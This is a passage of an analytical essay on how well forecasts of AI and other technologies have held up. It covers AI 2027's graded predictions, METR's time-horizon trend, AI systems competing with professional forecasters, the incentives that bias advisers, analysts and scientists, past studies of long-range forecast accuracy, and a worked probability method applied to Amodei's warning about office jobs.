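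| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. One reason for the error was the assumption that scores rise by a steady number of points. If a score tends to double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will quickly fall behind. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and had often chosen a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

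These results establish the direction of the error more firmly than its size. Test scores and revenue both rise when models improve, so the measures are far from independent. Todd mostly compares central estimates with outcomes, which is a weak test of calibration. Forecasters who always expect rapid progress would also look accurate after eighteen months of it.

The finding also doesn't apply to employment forecasts. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effects on jobs or economic output by now, and there have been none.

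Todd's verdict on company leaders is the most doubtful. Todd says that when they predicted something within six months, it usually took six to 18. That error is small in months, but at the upper end the event took three times as long as predicted. Measured the same way, Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was off by a factor of about four in the other direction.

A website that grades prominent predictions as they were stated is harsher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by August 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It marked three claims by company leaders as wrong:

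- Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.
- Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of it.

Five forecasts are far too few to establish a hit rate, and the site selects the most attention-grabbing claims. Still, a customer or regulator who relied on those dates would have been misled. Amodei's claim came much closer to being true at AI companies in 2026, so he was more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing.

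### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. It includes enough numbers to be checked against events. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

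The two men calculated a pace for each measure by comparing actual progress with predicted progress. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the forecast that AI agents would exist in 2025 but struggle to find many users.

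A slower pace delays the scenario's later events. The scenario came out about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of its pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events it places in early 2027 would happen in late 2027, and those it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 75%, the same events would run from the summer of 2027 to late 2028.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging categories of predictions gives the 65% figure, averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The forecasters also had to estimate some of the outcomes themselves, such as how much AI speeds up AI research. They did publish the alternative figures and every grade.

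A bigger problem is that the predictions for 2025 were the least controversial part of *AI 2027*. The scenario could be right about revenue and test scores but wrong that automated programming leads quickly to superintelligence, so it would be too generous to count accurate predictions for 2025 as support for the rest of it. It would also be unfair to treat 2027 as the date Kokotajlo and Lifland thought most forecasters should plan around. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median date for fully automated programming, and Lifland gave the early 2030s.

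### Extending METR's trend

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR times people on a range of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

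P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long, so a four-hour horizon would mean 80% success on one-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon was about one hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gives about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The newer figure comes from harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but even extending the trend underestimated progress.

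The choice of doubling time makes a large difference here, as it did in Kurzweil's projections. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |

These dates are extrapolated from the trend. A shortage of chips, money or useful training data could slow the trend, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

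The measure also leaves out much of what matters at work. The tasks are largely software problems, often with answers that a program can check. Real projects tend to have unclear goals, colleagues who disagree and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. If a project needs ten steps to go right and nobody catches errors, a system that succeeds at each step 50% of the time will complete the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step, it will complete the project about 11% of the time.

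METR's horizon is therefore useful for forecasting AI's software capabilities, less useful for forecasting deployment, and poor for forecasting employment. It is also easy to misread. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve originally shown with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the model that was supposed to produce the curve.

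### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model. It mentioned a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, whose estimate of one or two years was much closer.

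The best evidence comes from Metaculus, which has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. It compares a team of professionals with a team of the best AI systems. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

100 × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the probability the AI team gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the professionals gave. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons.

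| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the AI team gave the right answer a 50% probability, the professionals typically gave it 61%. At −0.26 the difference almost disappears. Either team could still be somewhat better, because the p-value of 0.935 reported for this one season implies a margin of error of about six points either way.

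The professionals also kept an advantage as individuals. They took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of AI systems for a team also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. They held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that they finished first and second. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the final result supports his view that AI systems had become hard to beat.

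ForecastBench provides weaker evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on the newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but it is right that such estimates are a poor substitute for a live contest. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters.

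Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none clearly beat the market price they were given. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median both came close. On those questions, an AI system may match superforecasters mostly by using the same prices sensibly.

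Almost all of these contests cover events weeks or months away. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how AI's skill declines on less conventional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Testing an AI system on decades-long forecasts is harder still. If a model is asked to forecast the year 2020 from the viewpoint of 1995, its training data already includes what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment in which telling models to ignore their existing knowledge left a 52% gap in their Brier scores. A fair test has to use events whose outcomes are not yet known, so results for 25-year forecasts by today's AI systems will not be available until the 2050s.

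## What forecasters were rewarded for

Organisers of forecasting tournaments reward people for accuracy. Most other forecasters got money or attention years before anyone could know whether they were right, usually for something other than accuracy, such as winning a client or selling a book. Those rewards may help explain why some forecasters predicted changes too early and others predicted too little change.

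Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, argued that little innovation happens without shared ideas about the future, which help innovators find backers and agree on what to expect. A forecast can help its maker in both ways even if it turns out to be wrong.

A forecast may also come true because people act on it. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that computer chips would keep getting more powerful at a steady rate, and chip makers who believed him paid for the research that kept the trend going. But belief is not enough, since production engineers in the 1970s agreed just as firmly that the automatic factory was coming, and it did not arrive on time.

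### Selling advice

Clients who expect little to change have little reason to hire an adviser, so advisers gain by predicting large changes soon. Dubach writes in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that consultancies sell AI projects by telling clients that competitors are already moving and that waiting is too risky. Accenture alone expected $3 billion in generative AI bookings in its 2025 financial year. This incentive is a reason to check a consultancy's forecasts, but it does not show that they are wrong.

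Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner's analysts over several years. They call firms like Gartner "promissory organisations" because these firms constantly produce claims about the future and help shape the markets they describe. The analysts seemed to take the most care when someone could complain. Gartner's Magic Quadrant ranks technology suppliers by "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Suppliers can lose sales if they rank low, so they often dispute the results. One analyst said his reports took 42 days to get through review, and as many as 17 colleagues might examine a controversial one. Broad predictions about an industry's future had no obvious losers, and analysts appeared to put much less work into them.

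Gartner's opinion could also change the outcome. An English council choosing software asked Gartner about a new supplier. The analysts had never heard of the company and advised against it. Another analyst then met the supplier and was impressed, but the council dropped it anyway. If suppliers that Gartner favours do well, it may be partly because customers followed its advice.

Advisers who keep misleading their clients may eventually lose them. This should discourage errors about next year's sales much more than errors about 2040, because clients will discover the sales errors while they are still deciding whether to renew.

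### Raising money

Founders and scientists usually need money before they have anything to sell. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) points out that promises matter most at this stage, when nobody has yet shown that the technology is useful. Investors choose between rival projects, so the founder who promises the largest market or the earliest date has an advantage. The driverless-car promises of the 2010s fit this explanation. But engineers who believed those dates would have announced them too, so the pattern does not prove that the need for money caused the error.

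The stock market provides better evidence. Brokerage firms employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings, and many of these firms also earn fees by helping the same companies sell shares. Companies prefer brokers whose analysts are positive about them, and analysts' forecasts are too optimistic on average. Comparing analysts whose firms earn these fees with other analysts shows only an association, because brokers may seek business from companies they already admire.

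Hong and Kacperczyk's *Competition and Bias* uses brokerage mergers to get around this problem. When two brokerage firms merge, they usually dismiss one of the two analysts who cover the same company, so competition among analysts falls for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. The paper compares 948 stocks affected by 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005 with similar unaffected stocks. The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. For a $100 share, that adds 15 cents to a typical overestimate of about $2.70.

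Analysts at firms that had not merged also became more optimistic, so the merged firms hadn't simply kept their most optimistic staff. The effect was strongest for companies covered by five or fewer analysts. This is good evidence that incentives cause error, since the analysts became less accurate when they had less competition. However, these were forecasts of annual earnings, which everyone could soon check.

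Competition may do less to reduce bias in longer-term forecasts. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, studied companies added to Estimize, a website that publishes earnings forecasts from the public. Professional analysts' short-term forecasts for those companies became less biased, but their longer-term forecasts did not change.

Scientists who apply for research funds face similar pressure. The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes a government-funded bubble around expert systems in the 1980s, followed by a two-decade slump in AI. Excessive promises therefore hurt the field as a whole, though an individual researcher could still gain by making them.

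According to TWiT's summary of Haigh's research, the funding cuts of the 1970s mainly hurt a few elite laboratories, including those at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, while the rest of the field grew. Minsky and Simon worked at those two universities, so their bold forecasts may have contributed to the cuts. But Congress was also restricting military spending on basic research at the time.

Researchers can sometimes win support without grand promises. Gardner, Samuel and Williams, in *Sociology of low expectations*, studied doctors using deep brain stimulation to treat children with movement disorders. They found that modest, uncertain claims also helped keep the project going.

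### Attracting readers

Editors and broadcasters want forecasts that people will notice. A forecast that next year will be much like this one is often right but makes a dull headline, so this incentive should favour extreme forecasts, whether hopeful or frightening. Life's 1970 account of Shakey, for example, was exciting but badly wrong.

Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. "Boomsters" gave an average probability of 65% to great improvements that happened only 15% of the time. "Doomsters" gave an average probability of 70% to disasters that happened 12% of the time. Tetlock says the media gave both groups lavish attention and seldom penalised their mistakes.

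These figures show overconfidence, but not that publicity caused it. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that experts who habitually weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less prominent (r = 0.28). This habit accounts for only about 8% of the variation in prominence. Tetlock thinks the cause runs in both directions, because reporters like to quote confident experts, who also seek out reporters.

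Tetlock calls experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combine many ideas "foxes". In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he said that hedgehogs had made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, although foxes were right more often. A pundit who makes ten unrelated forecasts, each with a 15% chance of coming true, has an 80% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and will seem far-sighted if the audience remembers only the successes.

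### Influencing policy and appearing cautious

People who want a government to act can benefit from making a danger seem larger or closer. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists must mention every doubt but also need media coverage to win public support, and simple, dramatic statements get more of it. He hoped they could be both honest and effective. The 1964 committee that warned Lyndon Johnson about automation was also promoting a guaranteed income, and its forecast was too alarming. But its members may have wanted the policy because they believed the forecast.

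Climate scientists had the same motive but often erred in the opposite direction. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined earlier evaluations of forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the panel forecast that sea levels would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but they rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

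Brysse and her colleagues suggest that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones, partly because they value restraint and partly because they fear being accused of alarmism. A scientist who predicts a disaster that never comes may be ridiculed for years, while one who misses a disaster along with everyone else can share the blame. People who care about their reputation for caution are therefore likely to underestimate change.

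The evidence for this explanation shows only an association. Brysse and her colleagues acknowledge that they had few forecasts to examine and that other causes are possible. The IPCC's first report also predicted too much warming. The climate researcher Alexis Berg rejects the broader claim that scientists completely underestimated climate change, and says in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

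The best data do not support fear of ridicule as the reason so many people recently underestimated AI. Superforecasters were competing on accuracy, and AI researchers did not have to put their names to their survey answers, yet both groups expected too little progress. They may have assumed that AI would keep improving at its earlier pace. Reputation probably matters more when experts speak in public.

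### After a forecast fails

Forecasters usually face no consequences for a wrong prediction, because nobody checks. Pollock and Williams saw a rare exception when a Gartner analyst reviewed his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, very few people raised their hands. He then asked who offered courses taught partly online. A few more people raised their hands, and he said that "part of it is coming".

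He had also predicted that Western Governors University, an online institution, would have a dramatic effect on higher education. The audience laughed, and he replied that it had at least made other universities think about technology. His prediction was better than it looked that day, because the university later became one of the largest in the United States. Pollock and Williams saw no sign that the misses had damaged his reputation, but they were watching a friendly audience and could not tell whether any clients had left.

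Forecasters can also postpone the predicted date, and sometimes they should. Suppose that in 2020 someone thinks a machine is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, so the middle date is 2030. If the machine has not arrived by 2026, the middle of the remaining period is 2033, and the forecaster should move the date by three years even without other new evidence. Someone who says "ten years away" in both 2020 and 2026 has moved the date by six years and should explain why.

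Another response is to redefine the claim. In 2016 the futurist Jim Carroll wrote that, by some estimates, 80% of jobs "might not exist in the same form" in ten years. In *Monday Mining*, Carroll (2026) admits that nowhere near 80% of jobs vanished, but gives himself credit for "not in the same form" and calls the forecast "Right instinct, wrong verb". His original claim did include that qualification, and Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate was also qualified. But almost every job changes a little in ten years, so the reinterpreted forecast could hardly have failed.

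Finally, forecasters can grade themselves generously, as Kurzweil did when he counted predictions that were "essentially correct". The consultancy Fuld gave itself 18 points out of 21, or 86%, for seven claims about energy in 2025. Its *Fact Check Scorecard* awarded three points for an accurate claim, two for a partly accurate one, and one for an inaccurate one, so a forecaster who got everything wrong would score 33%. With two, one, and zero points instead, Fuld would have scored 79%.

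### A futurist grades his own work

The most thoughtful defence of professional futurists comes from Andy Hines, who later found that 49% of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts had come true. In 1997 he and two colleagues published 107 forecasts for 2025, from a project sponsored by 18 large organisations. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines judged that 66% were "on track", 22% needed "a boost", 8% were "coming soon" and 4% were "already happening".

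None of his categories meant "wrong", and because the forecasts had 16 years left to run, his ratings were partly new forecasts. He found it striking that Edward Cornish, the former editor of *The Futurist*, had found 68% accuracy for 34 forecasts the magazine printed in 1967. But Cornish had asked a different question, whether each forecast was right or wrong after 30 years.

Some of Hines's grades were very optimistic. One forecast was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. He wrote that this would not happen if present trends continued, yet marked it as on track. In the United States, the figure was still above 80% in the mid-2020s. He also thought the world was on track to water dry regions with Antarctic icebergs, which nobody was doing by the end of 2025. He was right about other forecasts, including effective machine translation and AI that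 would help people at work.

To his credit, Hines asked more than a dozen other futurists to grade the same list, and published their lower scores. Their average was 3.42 and his was 4.05, on a scale where 3 meant "needs a boost" and 4 or 5 meant "on track". A forecast that had already come true got only 1 point. Hines later wrote that he is usually a soft grader and had been deliberately tough on Kahn and Wiener, so his 66% and 49% can't show which group forecast better.

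Hines argues, as Helmer did in 1977, that accuracy matters less than usefulness. Clients act on a forecast at about the time they receive it, and a correct forecast they file away does them no good. He is right, but some clients rely on a forecast's date, for example to decide when to build a factory. Hines also says futurists have little incentive to re-examine old forecasts, which is a good reason for someone else to do it.

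### When interested parties know more

Distrusting interested parties is a sensible starting rule, and the banking crisis offers an example. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, an analyst at a small brokerage firm, published a very negative report on Citibank, which more than twenty other analysts also covered. Hong and Kacperczyk write that her report forced the others to release bad news they had been holding back. Anecdotes suggest that such whistle-blowers tend to come from firms with less investment-banking business to lose.

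But the rule would also have led people to ignore some good forecasts. In 1984, the year Drew McDermott warned of an "AI Winter", his fellow AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky also told businesses to expect disappointment. Market analysts were still forecasting a boom in 1985, but the market for specialised Lisp computers collapsed in 1987, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. Schank and Minsky knew how limited the programs were and had lived through the funding cuts of the 1970s. They also had a stake in AI's popularity, and a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests deserves extra weight.

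Insiders can also be right when a forecast benefits them. In 2025 the leaders of AI companies expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were more accurate, though many of their dates were too early. They had seen results from unreleased models and knew how much computing power they had ordered. Waymo knew which cities it was preparing when it promised to reach ten in 2026. Financial ties do not always produce bias either. *Common Ownership and Analyst Forecasts* found that analysts connected to companies through common ownership were no more biased than unconnected analysts covering the same companies.

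Private information helps a forecaster only if it bears on the question. General Motors knew how many robots it planned to buy by 1990, but not whether they would be good enough at assembly work. Knowing about a company's unreleased products may help a lot in predicting the next year, but very little in predicting employment in twenty years. Insiders' forecasts are therefore most useful on matters the company can already observe or control, and least useful on how customers, governments or the whole economy will respond.

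### Changing the rewards

Organisers can reward honesty by using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters who overstate or understate their confidence make their expected score worse. The table compares the Brier score with two simpler rules for a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely.

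| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected gap without squaring (lower is better) | Chance of being marked right if anything above 50% means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.248 | 0.498 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.480 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.280 | 0.440 | 60% |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 | 60% |

A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely gets the best expected Brier score by saying 60%, because the score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the organisers don't square the gap, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. If they only check whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, the forecaster loses nothing by claiming certainty. Muehlhauser found that some long-range studies planned to check their forecasts but did not use a proper scoring rule, which is one that rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe.

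Paying only the forecaster with the best score can encourage people to exaggerate, even when the scoring rule itself rewards honest forecasts. Suppose ten people all believe an event is 60% likely. If they all say 60%, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them says 80% instead, that person's chance rises to 60%, because they win whenever the event happens. Organisers can avoid this by paying everyone according to their score, or by ranking people over many questions.

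Public bets make forecasters pay for mistakes, but the stakes are often small compared with what the forecast earns. Suppose a speaker privately gives a prediction a 20% chance and accepts an even bet of $1,000 on it. The expected loss is $600, but if the prediction brings in $10,000 in speaking fees, making it is still profitable. A bet also shows only that the forecaster finds the odds acceptable, not what probability they assign to the prediction.

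Scheduled reviews stop forecasters from waiting until their record looks good. Vox's Future Perfect team publishes probabilities every 1 January and checks them every 31 December. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) reports that four of the team's 23 predictions failed. The team scored each prediction only by whether its probability was on the correct side of 50%, so the hit rate doesn't measure calibration. Other companies share less. Stratfor's annual scorecard is an internal assessment that only subscribers can read in full, and Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers only "some of" its hits and misses.

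Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more informative because it compares survey forecasts with actual scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 62% and the result was 82%. The comparison shows the direction and size of each error, and respondents could learn from their errors after only about a year.

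## How much weight to give an AI forecast made today

Few forecasters have a long record of scored predictions, so the best evidence for how far to believe an AI forecast is often how similar forecasts turned out. Four studies have checked large collections of old forecasts to see which kinds did better.

### What the comparisons found

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes, including method, horizon and subject. The work began as a US Defense Department project that checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy (2026). A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

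Only a forecast's method and horizon made a statistically significant difference to its success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. Quantitative forecasts did better than those based on judgement, although the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

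Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and uses the same 30% rule. Researchers looked for at least two independent sources for each outcome and could check 435 forecasts. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

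| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Source of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | One NASA report and two UN reports |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | One NASA report |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% | Five reports, mostly on the world economy and environment |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | Mainly an OECD report and *The Year 2000* |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | The 1964 RAND survey, except for one forecast |

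The effect of the forecasting method is hard to separate from differences between the documents, so this is a weaker case for extending trends instead of asking experts than it looks. Success rates varied widely even among the three quantitative reports, at 68%, 43% and 20%. The subjects also differed, with the RAND panel predicting thinking machines and personality drugs while one of the UN reports predicted the growth of cities.

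The judging also lowered the RAND panel's score. The panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins counted this as a failure because the bazooka had existed since 1942, although the panel presumably had something newer in mind.

The earlier finding about experts did not hold in this sample. Excluding a few extreme errors, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true, whether on time or not, compared with 52 of the 78 quantitative ones.

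### Doubts about the baselines

Mullins puts the success rate of random guessing at 21%, assuming that the guesser picks any horizon from 1 to 36 years and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so its chance of success is 7 in 59, or 12%. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window and a 32% chance.

Muehlhauser finds neither this baseline nor the one in the earlier study convincing. One weakness is that a new technology may not arrive within 59 years, or at all. Another is that a population figure is much easier to guess than the date of an invention.

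Mullins concludes that every method beats guessing, even though expert opinion scored below 21%. But Mullins tested only whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, so a method could pass without being better. In an appendix analysis that includes the extreme errors, expert opinion was significantly worse than guessing.

About a third of the forecasts succeeded at every horizon, whether ten years or more than twenty. But the permitted error grows from three years either way at ten years to nine years either way at thirty, so the similar success rates don't show that long-range forecasts are as accurate as short-range ones. The long-range technology forecasts in the sample succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study. Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the difference.

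Both studies report that forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. In the second study, however, researchers could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which accounted for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. Most of the other 187 were presumably too early, so the finding understates how often forecasts err in that direction.

### Military technology and the limits of expertise

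Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology, nearly all for 2020, from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. At least four scientists from a group of ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's list.

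The scoring rules were lenient. A technology counted if any advanced country had tested a complete working system, even if no army used it, so these were capability forecasts. Forecasts also lost no credit if the technology arrived early. For example, a book published in 2000 forecast a precision-guided mortar round, but Sweden's army already had such rounds in the 1990s.

Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements, and they acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that the five sources failed to predict. But they were strict about hedged statements, which they turned into plain ones. If a source wrote that something was possible given enough progress, the judges had to decide whether it existed.

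The oldest of the four studies is the most informative about expertise. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

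Accuracy also varied widely by field. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that 18% of 22 housing forecasts were right, compared with 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials. The median across 18 fields was 45%. Some of that spread is luck, because there were only about 20 forecasts in a field.

The most useful finding from these studies is that accuracy has varied with the kind of claim. Forecasts about information technology have done better than forecasts about physical systems, and forecasts of technical change have done better than forecasts of its social effects. None of the studies gives a percentage that a reader can apply directly to an AI forecast.

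### From a headline to a probability

A reader can turn this evidence into a rough probability in five steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is a capability, deployment or employment forecast, and write down the event and the deadline. Split any claim that mixes them.
2. Find a base rate by asking how often comparable events have happened in a period of the same length. If several comparisons seem reasonable, keep the whole range.
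3. Check how well the forecaster's method has worked at that horizon.
4. Look for the source's scored record on the same kind of claim.
5. Group together sources that rely on the same data or argument, and count each group once.

The third and fourth steps overlap. If a source has a long record of its own, that record should replace the record of its method, because otherwise the same failures count twice.

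Here is an invented example. A consultancy predicts that a large insurer will settle all its motor claims without human staff by the end of 2029. Similar promises have come true on time in about 30% of cases, so the reader starts at 30%. How far the prediction should move that estimate depends on how often the consultancy predicts things that arrive, and how often it predicts things that do not. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

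new odds = old odds × (share predicted among developments that arrive ÷ share predicted among those that do not)

The table compares an eager source, which predicts most things, with a more selective one.

| | Eager source | Selective source |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted among developments that arrive | 90% | 80% |
| Share predicted among developments that do not | 60% | 20% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 1.5 | 4 |
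| Old odds (0.30 ÷ 0.70) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| New odds | 0.64 | 1.71 |
| New probability (odds ÷ (1 + odds)) | 39% | 63% |

The eager source misses fewer developments, but its positive forecasts add little because it also predicts most of the developments that never happen. Its negative forecasts are more informative. If it evaluates the insurer's plan and does not predict success, the ratio is 10% ÷ 40%, or 0.25, and the probability of success falls to about 10%. A negative forecast from the selective source gives the same ratio (20% ÷ 80%).

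Published records seldom include both of the shares that this calculation needs. Most scorers report a hit rate for the predictions someone made, but don't list the developments that the person could have predicted and didn't. If the hit rate comes from closely similar claims, the reader can use it directly as the estimate, without also adjusting the odds, which would count the same record twice. For the eager source, the hit rate would be 39% on a set of claims of which 30% come true.

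The fifth step can matter more than any other. Suppose four more consultancies with the eager source's record make the same prediction. If all five worked independently, the combined ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the probability rises to 76%. If the other four copied the first, the probability stays at 39%. Real cases usually fall in between. AI forecasters often know one another, so their forecasts are seldom fully independent.

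### Amodei's warning about office jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The latest deadline for both forecasts is May 2030, but "could" doesn't give a probability. Under Mullins's rules, it means a 40–60% chance, and judges exclude such statements because they count as neither a yes nor a no.

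The monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10% in three episodes since 1948, in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. Three episodes in about 77 years give a base rate of roughly 18% for at least one in any five-year period. But the causes were a recession, a financial crisis and a pandemic, not automation.

A rough way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases in 15 five-year periods, that gives 1 in 17, or about 6%. If we gave Amodei's warning the selective source's likelihood ratio of 4, the probability would rise to 20%.

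Amodei's record is too short to justify a ratio that high. His best-known forecast that has come due, about how much code AI would write, expected the change too soon. That forecast also concerned software, which his company can observe directly. Wise's results are a reason not to assume that someone who understands a technology can foresee its social effects.

The claim about entry-level jobs would require an even sharper break with the past. Halving them in five years means losing about 13% a year. Telemarketing, one of the fastest-shrinking occupations in the official figures, took ten years to lose half its jobs. No statistical agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so anyone judging the forecast would also have to choose a definition.

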